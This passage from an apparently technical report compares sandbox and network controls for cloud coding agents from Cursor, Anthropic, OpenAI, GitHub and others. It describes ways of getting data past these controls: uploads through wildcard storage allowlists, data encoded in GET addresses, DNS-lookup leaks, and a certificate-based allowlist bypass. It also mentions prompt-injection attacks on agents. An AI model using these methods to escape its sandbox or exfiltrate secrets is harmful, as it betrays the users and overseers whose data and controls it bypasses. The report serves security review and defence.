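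A team administrator can set a default mode, but developers can override it. Only Enterprise customers can lock the setting, so on other plans a developer can work with open access even if the administrator has chosen an allowlist.

Cursor encrypts stored secrets and lets customers mark them as redacted. It removes the values of redacted secrets from the tool calls that the model sees and from saved transcripts, and rejects commits that contain them. This is a sensible guard against accidental leaks, but a hostile program could still send out any secret that the tests need to read. Scanning for an exact value might also miss an encoded copy, much as AWS's text filter missed an address that a program assembled while running. Cursor does not say whether its scanner looks for encoded values.

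Cursor also has a proxy for Git traffic, but its purpose differs from Anthropic's. It sends the traffic from a few fixed IP addresses, so that a company can configure GitHub to accept connections only from those addresses. Cursor does not say that the proxy stores the token.

### Allowlists that include rented storage

An allowlist would have blocked Rehberger's remote control of Jules, but it protects much less if anyone can open an account at a permitted address, as with Anthropic's API in Claude's chat sandbox.

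Cursor's agents upload screenshots to a single Amazon storage bucket, so customers with an allowlist have to permit its address. In a note about these screenshots, Cursor tells customers to enter the bucket's exact name and never a wildcard for Amazon storage in the region, because the wildcard would permit every bucket there, including an attacker's.

Anthropic's default allowlist for Claude Code has well over a hundred entries, including a wildcard for all of amazonaws.com. Others cover Google's cloud services, Cloudflare's file storage and Datadog, which collects other companies' logs. *Internet Access*, a guide to Amazon's coding agent Kiro, also includes amazonaws.com in its list of common dependencies. OpenAI's preset for Codex omits that domain but includes several sites that host other people's code.

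The list includes such entries because many packages and container images sit in rented storage under names that change, and builds would break without them. Anthropic also passes traffic through a security proxy that it says protects against malicious requests, but it does not describe the checks. The list appears to allow uploads to an attacker's storage bucket, though no public test confirms this.

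GitHub lets customers permit a single path on a website, such as one project's folder in a package registry, while its firewall blocks the rest of the site. This works well for a company's own registry, where the paths are known, but would be tedious for public packages that come from dozens of places.

### Limits on request types

OpenAI lets Codex customers restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally fetch information. This setting blocks POST and PUT requests, which are usually needed to upload a file. It would have prevented the kind of upload that took files out of Claude's sandbox, even if the same address were on the list of allowed destinations.

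A GET request can still carry data in its address. Many web servers accept addresses of about 8,000 characters, and a common encoding turns every three bytes into four characters. The 50,000-byte medical report from the DNS example would become about 66,700 characters and fit in nine requests.

An attacker also has to be able to read those addresses. If the agent can contact only GitHub and a package registry, those services log the requests, and the attacker may never see the logs. Storage companies, however, often let customers log requests to their own buckets, so limiting request types is most useful when the allowlist excludes rented storage.

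The setting can also break legitimate work. Git normally uses a POST request when it downloads code over the web, so an agent that needs another repository during a task may fail to get it. Codex avoids much of this problem by cloning the main repository first.

### Logs and disposable machines

Logs help people find out what an agent did, usually afterwards. GitHub links each Copilot commit to the session that produced it, and Anthropic adds a similar link to Claude Code commits. A reviewer who finds an odd function can then trace it to the bug report or web page it came from.

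Copilot's firewall warnings appear only when the firewall blocks a request, so data that leaves through a permitted address produces no warning. A company would need a record of successful connections to detect it. Anthropic's guide listed an audit trail of the hostnames that sessions looked up in July but no longer mentioned one by November, though Anthropic may still keep it.

Attackers can also steal secrets from logs. Foma (2026), a personal site, summarises an incident report that Cursor published in November. By this account, an intruder obtained a key to storage that Cursor shared with Fireworks, a company it worked with. The storage held records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from customers who had allowed Cursor to use the records for training. A small number of the records, from less than 0.01% of customers, still contained credentials.

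The intruder used those credentials to get into other services and then into Cursor's internal systems. The attack ended with a malicious copy of a popular extension in Cursor's marketplace. Up to 5,000 users may have received it in about eleven hours. Foma does not say how many of the records came from cloud agents. Redacting secrets before saving a transcript would address this problem if it caught them all, but deleting the agent's machine would not, because the transcripts were stored elsewhere.

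Discarding a machine also removes anything an attacker left on it, such as Park's background program in ChatGPT's sandbox. Anthropic takes Claude Code's snapshot when setup finishes, so packages that the agent installs during a session do not reach other sessions, and hidden instructions that arrive after setup cannot plant a program in the snapshot.

If the setup script installs a bad package, every new session would start with the package's files already on disk until the snapshot expires or Anthropic rebuilds it after a change to the script or the permitted hosts. Codex's shorter limit on how long it keeps a snapshot is safer in this respect, although rebuilding reinstalls the package if the registry still offers it.

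A session can also last longer than the few minutes it spends working. Anthropic pauses an idle machine, saves its files, and restores it when the user returns. It later reclaims the machine, after which a returning user gets a new one. Deleting a machine does not recover data that has already left it or remove code that the agent has pushed.

### Documented controls and independent tests

The comparison of defaults mostly shows what providers intend. Classmethod's test and oikon48's inspection are useful, but neither writer tried to get a secret past Claude Code's proxy. BeyondTrust successfully attacked Codex, and OpenAI then fixed the flaw. That research concerned setup, so it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI removes every secret before the agent starts. Rehberger tested Devin and Jules in 2025, before Cognition and Google introduced several of the controls they now describe.

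GitHub warns that attackers may bypass Copilot's firewall. The warning is more candid than most security documentation, but it includes no example or success rate. Customers therefore can't tell how much time or expertise a bypass would take, or whether an AI model could manage one within hours.

DNS would be a good place for outside researchers to start. ChatGPT, Claude and AgentCore all leaked data through DNS lookups while their ordinary network restrictions were working. OpenAI, GitHub and Cursor explain which domains their coding agents may contact, but their guides to these settings do not cover what happens when a program only looks up a domain that is not on the list. A researcher could test this by trying to send a harmless message through lookups of a domain they own.

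A test of a similar product in October 2026 is a reason not to rely on the documentation alone. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, describes how the security startup AIR bypassed the network allowlist in Vercel Sandbox, a service developers use to run code in isolation. AIR used a specially made certificate to get an approved server to contact an unapproved one and send data to it. Vercel had not yet patched the flaw.
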